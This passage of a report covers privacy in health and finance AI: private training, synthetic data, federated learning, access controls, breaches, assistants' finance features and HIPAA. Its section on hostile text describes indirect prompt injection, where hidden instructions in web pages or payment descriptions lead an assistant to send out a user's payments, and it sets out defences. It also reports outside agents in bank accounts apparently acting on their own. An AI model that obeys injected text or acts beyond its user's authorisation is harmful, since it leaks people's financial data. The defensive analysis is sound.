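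This method discarded about 70% of the training data, shrinking the smaller collection from 475,512 ECGs to 146,332 and the larger from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. Diagnosis became less accurate as protection increased, but the researchers think their results overstate how much accuracy is lost to protection. Part of the loss came from the discarded ECGs, and they tuned the training settings only for an epsilon of 100. Clipping per person would let the hospital keep all the ECGs. The hospital should also tune the settings again for the epsilon it plans to use.

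An average loss of accuracy can also hide larger losses for some patients. Models learn less about groups with few members in the training data, and *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), a study of medical imaging, warns that differential privacy can make this worse. Clipping most affects examples with large gradients, which are often unusual. A private model may therefore work worst for the patients who most need protection from membership inference, so the hospital should report accuracy by group as well as overall.

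### Protected forecasting models

Johansson and colleagues tested private training on N-HiTS, the more accurate of their two forecasting models, using the electricity data. They kept the clipping limit fixed and varied the noise. These are the shares of training records found at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

| Protection | Found by the classifier | Found by the likelihood-ratio test | Rise in forecast error |
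|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.12% | 3.32% | none |
| Clipping only | 5.69% | 3.02% | 4% |
| Clipping and noise of 0.2 | 5.71% | 2.85% | 6% |
| Clipping and noise of 0.8 | 4.91% | 1.91% | 11% |
| Clipping and noise of 1.0 | 3.26% | 1.88% | 19% |

The strongest setting cut the classifier's success by more than half, but the classifier still found over 30 times as many records as guessing would. The researchers give no epsilon for any of these models, so the table contains only measurements.

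The researchers tested the protected model only for leakage about individual records. Their person-level tests, the best of which had identified most of the people in an unprotected model's training data, may well still work. A 19% rise in error is a lot to accept for an uncertain benefit. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on images, ordinary measures against overfitting reduced leakage by more and made the model more accurate, so a developer should try those first.

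### Synthetic data

A hospital or bank can train a generator on its real records and share artificial ones instead. A generator can memorise real records and produce near-copies, so Ponomareva and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that artificial data are inherently private. The winning team in the competition on Czech bank transactions identified some members of the training data from the artificial data alone. If the developer trains the generator with differential privacy, the artificial data have the same guarantee as the generator, however many records it produces. The noise added during training makes the artificial data less faithful to the real records, with the greatest loss likely for rare events such as fraud.

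Fracarolli and colleagues instead used synthetic data as extra training examples. Their best method takes the embedding of a real patient's first 24 hours and changes it in small steps along the directions in which patients differ most. It searches for versions that an attacker would mistake for training data but that still teach the model something new. The researchers then retrained the model on equal numbers of real and synthetic examples.

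They attacked it with a simple test that flags a record if the model's error on it is below the average training error. They also compared their method with private training:

| Data and method | Forecast error | True-positive rate divided by false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, no protection | 0.505 | 3.55 |
| One hospital, synthetic examples | 0.500 | 1.43 |
| One hospital, private training | 0.745 | 0.99 |
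| Many hospitals, no protection | 0.560 | 1.32 |
| Many hospitals, synthetic examples | 0.561 | 1.13 |
| Many hospitals, private training | 0.823 | 1.00 |

A ratio of 1 means that the test does no better than guessing. The synthetic examples brought the ratio much closer to 1 without reducing accuracy. At the one hospital, however, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 64%. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives true-positive rates of about 66% before and 92% after. The test flagged more members than before and became less useful only because it also flagged many more non-members, which makes the lower ratio less reassuring.

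An attacker could respond by choosing a stricter threshold. The curves show that the synthetic examples also helped at low false-positive rates, but the researchers tried only tests based on the size of the error, which can miss leaks that the likelihood-ratio test detects. Synthetic examples may therefore be an easy extra protection, but they offer no guarantee, and the hospital would have to repeat the stronger tests before relying on this protection.

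Private training produced errors 47% higher on both datasets, and Fracarolli and colleagues conclude that the method is poorly suited to sparse clinical data. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite other research in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly. The intensive-care experiment gives some support for optimism. Raising the noise setting from 1.1 to 8 increased the error at the one hospital only from 0.745 to 0.832. If noise were the main problem, a sevenfold increase should have raised the error more. Clipping, or a learning rate 100 times the usual one, may account for much of the lost accuracy, and better tuning might recover it.

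### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning removes the need for a central collection of records that someone could steal. Knolle and colleagues note that it does not protect against attacks on the finished model, because the model has still learned from everyone's data. The model updates that hospitals share can also reveal training data, as the reconstruction attacks showed. Accuracy may fall if patients differ a lot between hospitals.

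Developers can add noise to federated training, but they should check whether the privacy guarantee covers each patient or only each recording. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026), each participant clips its gradients and adds noise before sending anything, so participants don't have to trust the server. The guarantee covers a single ECG recording over 50 rounds of training, and it is much weaker for a patient with ten recordings.

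In *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Time-Series Forecasting*, Gupta and Torra (2025) had each participant group its series into sets of at least k similar ones and replace each series with its group's average before training. This gives k-anonymity within each participant's data, as long as the series in a group come from different people. On electricity data, the lowest error with averaging was 0.102, compared with 0.0012 for the same kind of model trained centrally on the original data. These figures don't support the paper's claim that its results are comparable to those of ordinary central training.

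Averaging may not have caused all of that, because the federated models trained for three rounds and the central ones for 40, and the error often fell as the groups grew. On road-traffic data, one model did better with averaging. The researchers tested no attacks. The method also seems a poor fit for the bank, because averaging twelve customers' spending hides the unusual payments that a fraud model has to detect.

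Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose three hospitals want to send the values 5, 2 and 8 for one parameter. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Hospital | Real value | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | | +40 | +17 | 62 |
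| B | 2 | −40 | | +30 | −8 |
| C | 8 | −17 | −30 | | −39 |

The values sent add up to 15, the same total as the real values, because the random numbers cancel. The server can't work out A's value from 62 unless it learns A's secret numbers. Real systems generate these numbers with cryptography and must also handle hospitals that drop out midway.

Secure aggregation gives a strong but narrow guarantee. It barely reduces accuracy, since the sum of the hospitals' updates is the same apart from rounding. But if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum and see the other's. A server that works with every hospital except one can find the remaining hospital's update in the same way. The sum and the finished model may also reveal something about a patient.

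Secure aggregation works well with differential privacy because each hospital needs to add only part of the noise. Suppose nine hospitals need noise with a standard deviation of 3 in the total. If the server has access to each update, every hospital has to add that much noise to its own, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 9. If the server has access only to the sum, each hospital can add noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the required 3 in the total. The model is then more accurate for the same protection, provided the hospitals don't reveal their shares of the noise.

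### Removing a person after training

A patient may ask the hospital to remove their data after the encoder has been trained. Deleting their ECGs from the database doesn't change the model's parameters. The only simple method sure to remove the patient's influence is to delete the records and train a new encoder from scratch.

Retraining without the people who leave reduces accuracy very little when they are few, and it may take less computation than developers fear. Knolle and colleagues needed about 5.3 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each unprotected model on half the patients in their larger ECG collection. A hospital with a model of that size could collect removal requests and retrain every month. Retraining a foundation model with billions of parameters would take far more computation.

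Developers can reduce the retraining needed to remove a person's data by dividing people into groups. If the hospital split its patients into 20 groups and trained a separate model on each, it could remove a patient by retraining only one model. Each model would learn from only 4,000 patients, which would probably make it less accurate. The method suits predicting diagnoses better than producing embeddings. The hospital can average the predicted probabilities from 20 models, but it can't usefully average embeddings from 20 separate encoders because their numbers have no common meaning.

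Other methods adjust the finished model to undo what it learned from one person, for example by training it to make larger errors on that person's ECGs. These methods are fast, but most don't guarantee that the person's influence is removed from a large neural network. The hospital should use a likelihood-ratio test to compare the adjusted model with models retrained without that person's data. Unusually large errors are also a problem, because an outsider who notices them on someone's ECG could infer that the hospital had removed that person's data.

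Removing a person's data from a trained model can create new privacy risks. An outsider who kept the old version of the model can compare it with the new one, and the records on which the two differ most may belong to the person who left. Removal can also make other patients' records more vulnerable to attack, which is known as the privacy onion effect. Training with person-level differential privacy and a small epsilon largely avoids both problems, because the model is already close to the one the hospital would have obtained without that person's data.

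The hospital also has to find every copy of the data it is removing. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tracking where synthetic data go, and the hospital should also track embeddings, saved checkpoints and models that partners have built on the encoder. If anonymisation has destroyed the link between patients and training records, the hospital can't tell which records to remove. It should therefore keep that link in a separate, locked system. Before sharing the encoder, it should also decide whether partners must replace their copies when a patient leaves.

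## Controlling access to records, models and connected accounts

Access controls determine who can reach the records, models and connected accounts, and what those people can do there. The hospital needs these controls even if it trains its encoder carefully, because careful training does not protect patients if someone copies their ECGs from the database. A control that stops one kind of user may not stop another, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

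Staff need some of the data every day, and a few will be tempted to look up a neighbour. Contractors often have the same permissions but answer to another company's managers. Partners, such as the university and the monitor maker, keep copies on systems the hospital can't inspect, so it has to rely on a contract. Patients and bank customers should see only their own records. Intruders have no permission, but many use a stolen login, which gives them its owner's access. Limiting what a support worker can open therefore also limits what a thief can open with that worker's password.

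### Who needs which data

| Asset | Who needs it | Controls that fit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECGs and payment histories | Staff who prepare training data, the live fraud system, approved researchers | Separate roles, multi-factor login, encryption, tokens for account numbers, secure research environments | Someone with permission misuses what they can see |
| Embeddings | Partners who build their own classifiers | Release for a named purpose, with a deletion date | A partner predicts traits it agreed not to predict |
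| Parameters | Staff who run the service, and partners only if a service won't do | Encrypted storage, very few download rights | A partner's copy leaks or gets passed on |
| Prediction service | Lenders, shops and the monitor maker | A login for each partner, query limits, coarser outputs | A patient outsider spreads queries over months |
| Logs | Security staff and auditors | Short retention, storage that administrators can't alter | Reviewers miss slow copying |

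Separate roles give each person access only to the data their job requires. For example, the engineer who cuts ECGs into windows gets the recordings without the names, and the clerk who handles removal requests gets only the names and codes. Two people can still combine their access, and one person can still misuse data that their job requires.

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, so a stolen password is much less useful. A fake login page can still collect a phone code and pass it to the real site within seconds. This is harder with a physical key that responds only to the real site. Neither method stops a dishonest employee or someone who takes over a laptop that is already logged in.

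Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup unless the thief also has the key. But the database has to decrypt records for anyone with permission to read them, so an intruder using a stolen login can read the same records as the login's owner.

The bank can also replace card and account numbers with tokens, which are random values whose link to the real numbers is stored in a separate system. If the bank instead used a fixed public formula to convert each sixteen-digit card number, someone could recover the number by trying every possibility. When eight digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, only seven are unknown, and a laptop could try all ten million combinations in seconds. Even random tokens leave the payment history intact, and a few known purchases may be enough to identify the customer.

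In a secure research environment, researchers analyse the data on the hospital's own computers and can take away only approved results. The university could study the day-long recordings this way without receiving them. The approval step is the weak point, because a reviewer cannot tell by looking at a model file whether a researcher has hidden patient data in it. A model with one million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, enough room for roughly 33 uncompressed twelve-lead ECGs. Researchers could also export a model without realising that it had memorised patients' data. The hospital should therefore test a model before it leaves the environment, just as it would test its own.

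Query limits slow attacks on the prediction service. In the membership tests on ECG encoders described earlier, the attacker used up to 2,000 windows per person. If the hospital allowed each partner 10,000 windows a day, a full test of the 150 clinic patients would take 30 days, which would probably not deter a determined attacker. The monitor maker might also have a legitimate need for far more windows, since day-long recordings from 1,000 wearers would produce about 17 million, so a limit low enough to stop the attack could make the service useless.

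Coarser outputs, such as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of 0.8317, would hide some of the small differences that membership tests rely on. Some membership tests need only these labels. They work by altering a record slightly and seeing how easily the label changes, but they usually take many more queries, so coarser outputs and query limits are more useful together. Coarser outputs would also prevent lenders from choosing their own threshold for rejecting an applicant.

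Audit logs record who opened what and when. They can't prevent the first theft, and they work only if somebody reads them. If a support worker usually opens 40 accounts a day, an alert at 100 would catch a worker who suddenly copied thousands, but would miss one who opened five extra accounts a day for a year. Logs can also become another store of sensitive data. For most purposes, a hospital logging a partner's use of heart data can record the partner, the time and the number of signal windows without storing the signals themselves in the log.

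### The Change Healthcare breach

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the US company UnitedHealth, processes insurance claims and payments for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In May 2024, UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that criminals had used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a portal that let staff reach their work computers remotely. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication.

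The criminals then moved from that portal into other systems. According to the company's breach notice, they copied data between 17 and 20 February. On 21 February they launched ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment, and Change disconnected its systems. Pharmacies across the country had trouble processing prescriptions, and many medical practices went weeks without their usual income.

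Change later told the US health department that the breach affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the country's population. The stolen data varied from person to person but could include diagnoses, medicines, test results, insurance details and payment information. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, but a second criminal group later claimed to have the data.

The point of entry lacked multi-factor login, although Witty said company policy required it for systems reachable from outside. One stolen login should not have been enough to reach so many people's records. Stronger barriers between systems might have contained the intruders, and an alert on unusually large transfers might have stopped the copying during those four days. Encrypting the disks would have done little against someone who could use the systems as a member of staff.

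The hospital will need its own portal if partners are to query its encoder. It should require multi-factor login to the portal and run the encoder on a network with no route to the patient database, because the encoder doesn't need stored ECGs to process new ones.

### The Coinbase breach

Multi-factor login would not have prevented the Coinbase theft mentioned earlier, because the bribed support workers who copied the data were authorised to log in. Coinbase said in its May 2025 filing with the US financial regulator that these workers were outside the United States. According to a notice to the state of Maine, the breach began on 26 December 2024 and affected 69,461 people.

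In the months before the disclosure, the company's monitoring of audit logs had caught some support workers, one at a time, after they had opened records without a business need. The company dismissed them, but it did not conclude that these incidents belonged to one campaign until after the criminals emailed on 11 May to demand money.

Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the criminals demanded and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. The workers had no access to passwords or to the keys that control customers' cryptocurrency, and they could see only masked bank account numbers and the last four digits of social security numbers. But they could also see images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories, which were enough for the fraud.

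A bank could limit this kind of theft by letting support workers view only the last few weeks of a customer's payments, and only while that customer has an open request. Some customers would have to wait while a supervisor unlocked older payments. A bribed worker could still copy the records of everyone who called, but could no longer search the whole database for wealthy customers.

### Passwords and access tokens

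Customers can also give access away themselves. Someone who wants an AI assistant to look through their spending could hand over their banking password, or the bank could issue the assistant an access token. (This is different from the token that replaces a card number, although both are usually random strings.) The usual method works like this:

1. The app sends the customer to the bank's own login page, along with a list of the data it wants.
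2. The customer logs in there, chooses accounts and approves the request.
3. The bank gives the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token.
4. The app sends the token with every request for data, and the bank checks that the token is still valid and covers that account and that action.
5. The customer or the bank can cancel the token at any time without changing the password.

A password usually lets its holder do most of what the customer can do, whereas a token can limit an app to reading payments from one account for 90 days. The bank also knows which app is making each request. If the bank lets customers connect accounts to lenders' apps as planned, it should give each lender its own token that expires once the lender has made its decision. The bank still can't recover data that the lender has already copied, and a thief who steals a token can use it until somebody cancels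 it, unless the bank has restricted it to the lender's systems.

AI assistants often connect to bank accounts through a company such as Plaid. The assistant never receives the customer's bank password, but the connecting company may. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* advises customers who can't connect to check their username and password for typing errors, because Plaid may treat both as case-sensitive. This suggests that customers of some banks type their password into Plaid's form instead of the bank's.

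An assistant that has permission to read an account but not to act on it can't empty the account, whatever mistake it makes. However, it can still reveal everything it reads.

### What the banks object to

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* notes that this violates the banks' terms of service. Bank executives told Mills they often couldn't tell whether an agent was following its user's instructions, or whether the user had authorised it. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to act on their own.

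Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to people familiar with the decision, although a spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have also restricted outside agents. These reports come mostly from unnamed people at or close to the banks, which have a commercial interest in controlling access to their customers. However often agents misbehave, banks have difficulty telling a customer from an agent with the customer's password, because the login looks the same.

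Customers who give an AI agent access to their accounts could also be held responsible for what follows, subject to consumer-protection rules, Keverenge (2026) reports in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*. Bank of America emailed customers to ask them not to share their login details with AI assistants. In *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, Revell (2026) reports a similar warning from a group of global banks, which fears that agents that buy things could expose card details and weaken payment security.

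Companies that offer AI assistants rely mainly on the design of their finance features to control access. These features connect to accounts through Plaid and can't move money. Using Plaid addresses the banks' objection to shared passwords, at least for the assistant itself. Mills found that most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have had read-only access for years.

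OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes plans to go beyond reading data and let users apply for a credit card or book a tax expert inside ChatGPT, through partners such as the financial software company Intuit. If the assistant submitted applications, the banks' questions about instructions and liability would arise again, even if it never handled a bank password.

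### ChatGPT and Claude compared

OpenAI launched its finance feature in May 2026. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, followed on 5 November with a beta version described in Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). The companies' own pages give these terms:

| | ChatGPT Finances | Claude Personal Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | US users on Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | US subscribers on Pro, Max and Ultra plans |
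| Data received | Balances, transactions, investments and debts, plus an Experian credit report and score if the user connects them | Bank and account names, account type, last four digits, balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions |
| Power to move money | None | None |
| Use in training | Follows the user's general ChatGPT setting | No training on chats in the finance hub |
| How to revoke access | Disconnect an account or the whole feature; Experian has a separate connection | Unlink an account |
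| What follows | OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days | Claude can no longer see the account's data |

Claude receives less data, and can't see investment holdings, trades, interest rates or loan terms (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*). This makes it less helpful to someone planning for retirement, but a leak would also reveal less. Two years of transactions still support most of the inferences described earlier, such as whether the customer is expecting a child.

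Companies also make different promises about what happens when a user disconnects an account. OpenAI sets a deadline for deletion, and Plaid also deletes the data tied to the connection within 30 days, subject to its own policies. Anthropic promises on its launch page that Claude loses access, which does not necessarily mean that every copy is deleted, and refers users to its help centre for how long it keeps the data.

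Disconnecting an account doesn't remove what the assistant has already written. If a ChatGPT user asks about payments to a clinic and disconnects the account the next day, the answer stays in the chat history. ChatGPT may also have saved a debt or savings goal as a "financial memory" for use in later conversations. The user has to delete the chat and the memory separately. Under its general rules, Anthropic removes a deleted chat from its back-end systems within 30 days, but may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user has allowed training. Deleting a chat doesn't undo any training that has already used it.

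According to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat that has used linked accounts, and not to search that chat later. Era sells a competing way to connect accounts, so it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, though it presents the lack of memory as a shortcoming.

The rules also depend on how the data reach the assistant. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a page from March that predates the finance feature, sets out the general rules for ordinary chats. Together with the launch page, it gives three different answers for the same payment:

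| How the payment reaches Claude | Could Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|
| Through a linked account, in the finance hub | No |
| Through another connector, such as a file store | Not on the raw content, but possibly on anything copied into the chat |
| Through Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser | Yes, if the user allows training |
| In a statement pasted into an ordinary chat | Yes, if the user allows training |

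Anthropic may also use ordinary chats that it flags for safety review to improve its detection of misuse, whatever the user has chosen. A customer who knows only that "Claude doesn't train on my finances" could therefore paste a bank statement into an ordinary chat, where different rules apply.

Adding another company can also remove limits on what an assistant sees. Era offers a connector that shows Claude the investment holdings Claude's own feature leaves out, and it keeps a memory that carries over from Claude to ChatGPT. Era tells customers that no model provider trains on the data they share, a broader assurance than Anthropic's own rule about text copied into a chat. One Era account may also hold data from every bank the customer uses, in a form that several assistants can read.

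Many users will be new to linking their financial accounts. Ehsan cites Plaid figures showing that nearly two-thirds of US users who linked accounts to AI assistants had never used a personal finance app connected through Plaid. More than 800 AI companies build with Plaid, and the terms of two large ones are weak evidence of what the others' terms contain.

### Health records and wearables

OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced ways for users to connect health data in January 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space where users can add data from apps such as Apple Health and US users can also connect medical records through b.well. Anthropic let US subscribers on its Pro and Max plans connect medical records through HealthEx and laboratory results through Function. Connections to Apple Health and Android's Health Connect followed in beta. Both companies require users to opt in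 and let them withdraw access later.

OpenAI said at launch that it would not use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its foundation models, and that it would keep the space's memories separate from other chats. Its finance feature is less separate. Chats there follow the user's general training setting, and users can ask about their accounts in any ordinary conversation. There seems to be little reason to protect a payment to a fertility clinic less than the clinic's notes. Anthropic said that it would not train on users' health data, so its stated policy is more consistent across health and finance.

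These were the terms at launch, and companies change them. Anyone assessing a connection should save a dated copy of the current terms and check what happens to already synced data when a user withdraws access, since a promise to stop collecting data doesn't cover existing copies. They should also check this for intermediary services, because a patient who disconnects ChatGPT from b.well may still have records at b.well.

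The monitor maker, the hospital's partner, can protect wearers most simply by sending an assistant less data. To tell a wearer whether they slept badly this week, the assistant needs only seven nightly summaries. It doesn't need the week's raw pulse signal, from which another model could estimate the wearer's age or detect a pregnancy.

### Hostile text

The user's request and the documents an assistant reads all reach it as text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore put instructions in something the assistant is likely to read. NIST's taxonomy of attacks calls this indirect prompt injection.

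Suppose a customer asks an assistant to compare her energy bills with offers online. One of the websites contains instructions, invisible to her, for any assistant reading the page to include the user's recent payments in a request to another address. If the assistant follows them, the owner of that address receives the payment data. Nothing looks unusual to the customer, who gets an answer about energy prices, or to the bank, which receives a routine request for data under a valid token.

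The hostile text can also arrive with the bank data. The Australian customers who received abusive messages in payment descriptions could not control what other people wrote there. If a bank passes those descriptions on to apps, an attacker might similarly send someone a cent with an instruction in the description. A message or an outside document in a patient's medical record could also carry such an instruction.

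Such an attack doesn't have to succeed often. If each hostile text had a 1% chance of working and the chances were independent, an assistant that read 50 of them would follow the instructions in at least one about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An attacker can also send the same text to thousands of people. Companies train assistants to ignore these instructions and add filters to detect them. These defences lower the odds of success but can't guarantee that every attack will fail.

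It is safer to limit what a successful attack can achieve. To steal records this way, an attacker needs an assistant that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the assistant is completely fooled.

The most effective limit is probably to stop an assistant from opening web addresses or sending messages in any conversation where it has read account data. This would also prevent it from comparing the customer's bills with offers online, which is the kind of help she wanted. A compromise is to look up the offers in one conversation and pass only prices and supplier names, in a fixed format, to another where the assistant can read the bills.

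Asking the user to approve every outgoing message keeps the system more useful than blocking them all, but people soon approve requests without reading them, and a long web address can hide a lot of data. Read-only access prevents injected instructions from triggering payments but not from leaking data. Shorter histories reduce the amount of data that can leak. A token that covers 90 days of payments exposes about an eighth as much history as one that covers two years.

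Users can also keep strangers' text away from their accounts. ChatGPT's temporary chats can't read connected financial accounts, so they are a better place to summarise a document from someone the user doesn't know. Memory needs similar care, because a hostile instruction saved from one conversation could affect a later one.

The bank can send apps the merchant's name and a spending category but not the free text that the payer wrote. This would remove one route for hostile instructions to reach the assistant, and would keep abusive messages out of its answers. Customers would lose some useful notes, such as one showing that a flatmate's transfer was for the gas bill, so the bank could let them turn the text back on for people they have paid before.

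## Meeting the rules for health records and wearable data

The law that applies to a heart recording depends first on who holds it and in what role. Suppose a woman sends a heart recording from her smartwatch to her hospital, keeps a copy in the watch maker's app and gives another to an AI assistant. In the United States, different rules apply to these identical copies. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all three.

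The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, clearinghouses that convert claims data between formats, and healthcare providers that electronically carry out transactions such as billing (Congressional Research Service, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). It also binds their business associates, companies that handle patient information on their behalf. The GDPR instead distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, from processors, which follow a controller's instructions.

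| Who holds the recording | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | HIPAA | GDPR, as controller |
| Watch maker that sells to the public | Consumer-protection law | GDPR, as controller |
| Watch maker that monitors patients for a hospital | HIPAA, as business associate | GDPR, usually as processor |
| AI assistant the patient chose | Consumer-protection law | GDPR, as controller |
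| AI assistant the hospital bought to summarise records | HIPAA, as business associate | GDPR, usually as processor |

HIPAA can therefore cover a recording when an AI company holds it for a hospital but not when the same company holds it for the patient. If the hospital sends the recording to an app the patient has chosen, HIPAA protects only the hospital's copy.

*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes amendments that will cut the time a hospital has to answer a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15. They also provide for transfers at no charge to "personal health applications", meaning consumer apps not managed by a hospital, insurer or business associate. The amendments take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals then have another 180 days to comply, so the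 30-day limit still applies in December 2026.

### Removing eighteen identifiers

HIPAA's Privacy Rule restricts the use of health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one. It does not restrict de-identified information, and it offers two ways to de-identify a record. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both.

The first, called Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital removes, whether they relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Most of these are in the header of an ECG file, such as the name, the medical record number, the device's serial number and every part of a date except the year. The hospital groups ages over 89 into one category. It can keep the first three digits of a US postcode only if the area they cover has more than 20,000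 people.

How to treat the signal itself is less clear. The Safe Harbor list includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and any other unique identifying characteristic, which HHS describes as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification. The Boston study's matching results suggest that an ECG can meet that description. But if every ECG were a biometric identifier, no hospital could share one under Safe Harbor, even with all other data removed, and hospitals have long released ECG collections as de-identified. The guidance doesn't mention heart signals, and there appears to be no ruling on whether they count.

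The checklist also doesn't cover the intervals between a patient's visits. It requires removing the dates, but the intervals left in the time series can be enough to single someone out, as with the births in the Australian records.

Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital must not have actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. According to HHS, a hospital has actual knowledge if it is told that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients, but not if it has only read studies about re-identification. If the monitor maker tells the hospital that it holds named recordings from some of the same patients and software to match them, the hospital can probably no longer rely on Safe Harbor.

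This rule gives hospitals a reason not to test whether their own ECGs can be matched to patients. A hospital that finds it can match them knows more than one that has only read about the Boston study, and may lose Safe Harbor protection that it might have kept by not testing. The second route rewards testing, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### Asking an expert

The second route, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical experience to find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for the risk and doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree.

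HHS suggests that experts consider three properties of the data. These are its answers for familiar kinds of data, with an assessment of a heart signal alongside:

| Property | HHS's low-risk example | HHS's high-risk example | Heart signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stay the same? | Blood glucose | Birth date | Partly; matching gets harder over the years |
| Do named copies exist elsewhere? | Laboratory results, rarely outside healthcare | Public birth and marriage records | Rarely in public, but device makers and insurers may have them |
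| Does it set one person apart? | Birth year, sex and three postcode digits, unique for about 0.04% of Americans | Full birth date, sex and five postcode digits, unique for over half | Strongly, though less so in large collections |

The middle row matters most because its answer depends on who receives the data. A university with no named ECGs from these patients would struggle to identify anyone, but the monitor maker might do it easily. An expert could reasonably approve a file for the university and reject the same file for the monitor maker. HHS allows different versions for different recipients, provided that nobody can combine them to identify patients.

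Some experts put a time limit on their findings because technology and outside data change, and the hospital should ask for a time limit. The hospital can also keep a code that links each de-identified record to its patient, which it would need for removal requests. It must not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it.

HIPAA doesn't require the recipient to sign anything after either route. A contract that forbids re-identification is still worth having, because the monitor maker isn't bound by HIPAA and could otherwise try to match the recordings to its customers. For research, the hospital can also share a "limited data set", which may keep dates and postcodes but requires such a contract.

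### The Security Rule and its delayed update

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic patient information that has not been de-identified. HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* lists the duties now in force. A hospital must thoroughly assess the risks to its data, limit access to people whose role requires it, record and review activity on its systems, verify who is logging in, and protect data in transit. It must also train staff, plan for emergencies, and sign an agreement with each business associate before sharing data with them.

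The rule leaves the choice of measures largely to the hospital. Some measures are "required", but a hospital must adopt an "addressable" one only if it is reasonable for an organisation like it. Otherwise, the hospital must write down why not and use a reasonable alternative. Encryption is addressable, and the rule doesn't mention multi-factor login, which Change Healthcare's portal lacked.

In January 2025 HHS published a proposal to change this, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, which would make nearly every measure compulsory. According to an HHS fact sheet, hospitals would have to encrypt patient data, use multi-factor login, divide their networks into separate segments, scan for weaknesses every six months and commission a simulated attack every year. They would also need written procedures for restoring important systems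 within 72 hours.

Hospitals objected strongly to the proposal. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that it drew nearly 5,000 comments, and that more than 100 health systems and other providers sent a letter asking the department to withdraw it because of its cost and timetable. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a July note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the department moved the rule from its "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and changed the target date from May 2026 to July 2027. The firm expects only the less controversial parts to survive. In November, the EHR Association, a trade body for makers of medical-record software, was still asking in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) which encryption and password standards the proposal meant.

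The old rule therefore still applies. But a hospital that skips multi-factor login in December 2026 because the rule doesn't name it would have trouble defending that choice as reasonable after the Change Healthcare breach.

JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* reports the department's view that the Security Rule governs patient information in AI training data and in the algorithms that hospitals develop or use. If the encoder's parameters contain recoverable patient information, the hospital should protect the parameter file as it protects the ECGs.

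### Watches, apps and the Federal Trade Commission

A watch maker outside HIPAA is still regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies that offer personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw information from more than one source and that the company manages mainly for the individual. Amendments in force since July 2024 clarify that the rule covers health apps. A heart-monitoring app that takes readings from a sensor and can also import data from a phone would normally qualify. An AI assistant that combines a user's medical records with watch readings appears to qualify too, although the FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case over one.

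After a breach, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days. If the breach affects at least 500 people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time, and if at least 500 of them live in one state, it must also notify the media. Under this rule, a company that shares identifiable health data without the user's authorisation has committed a breach, even if no one hacked it.

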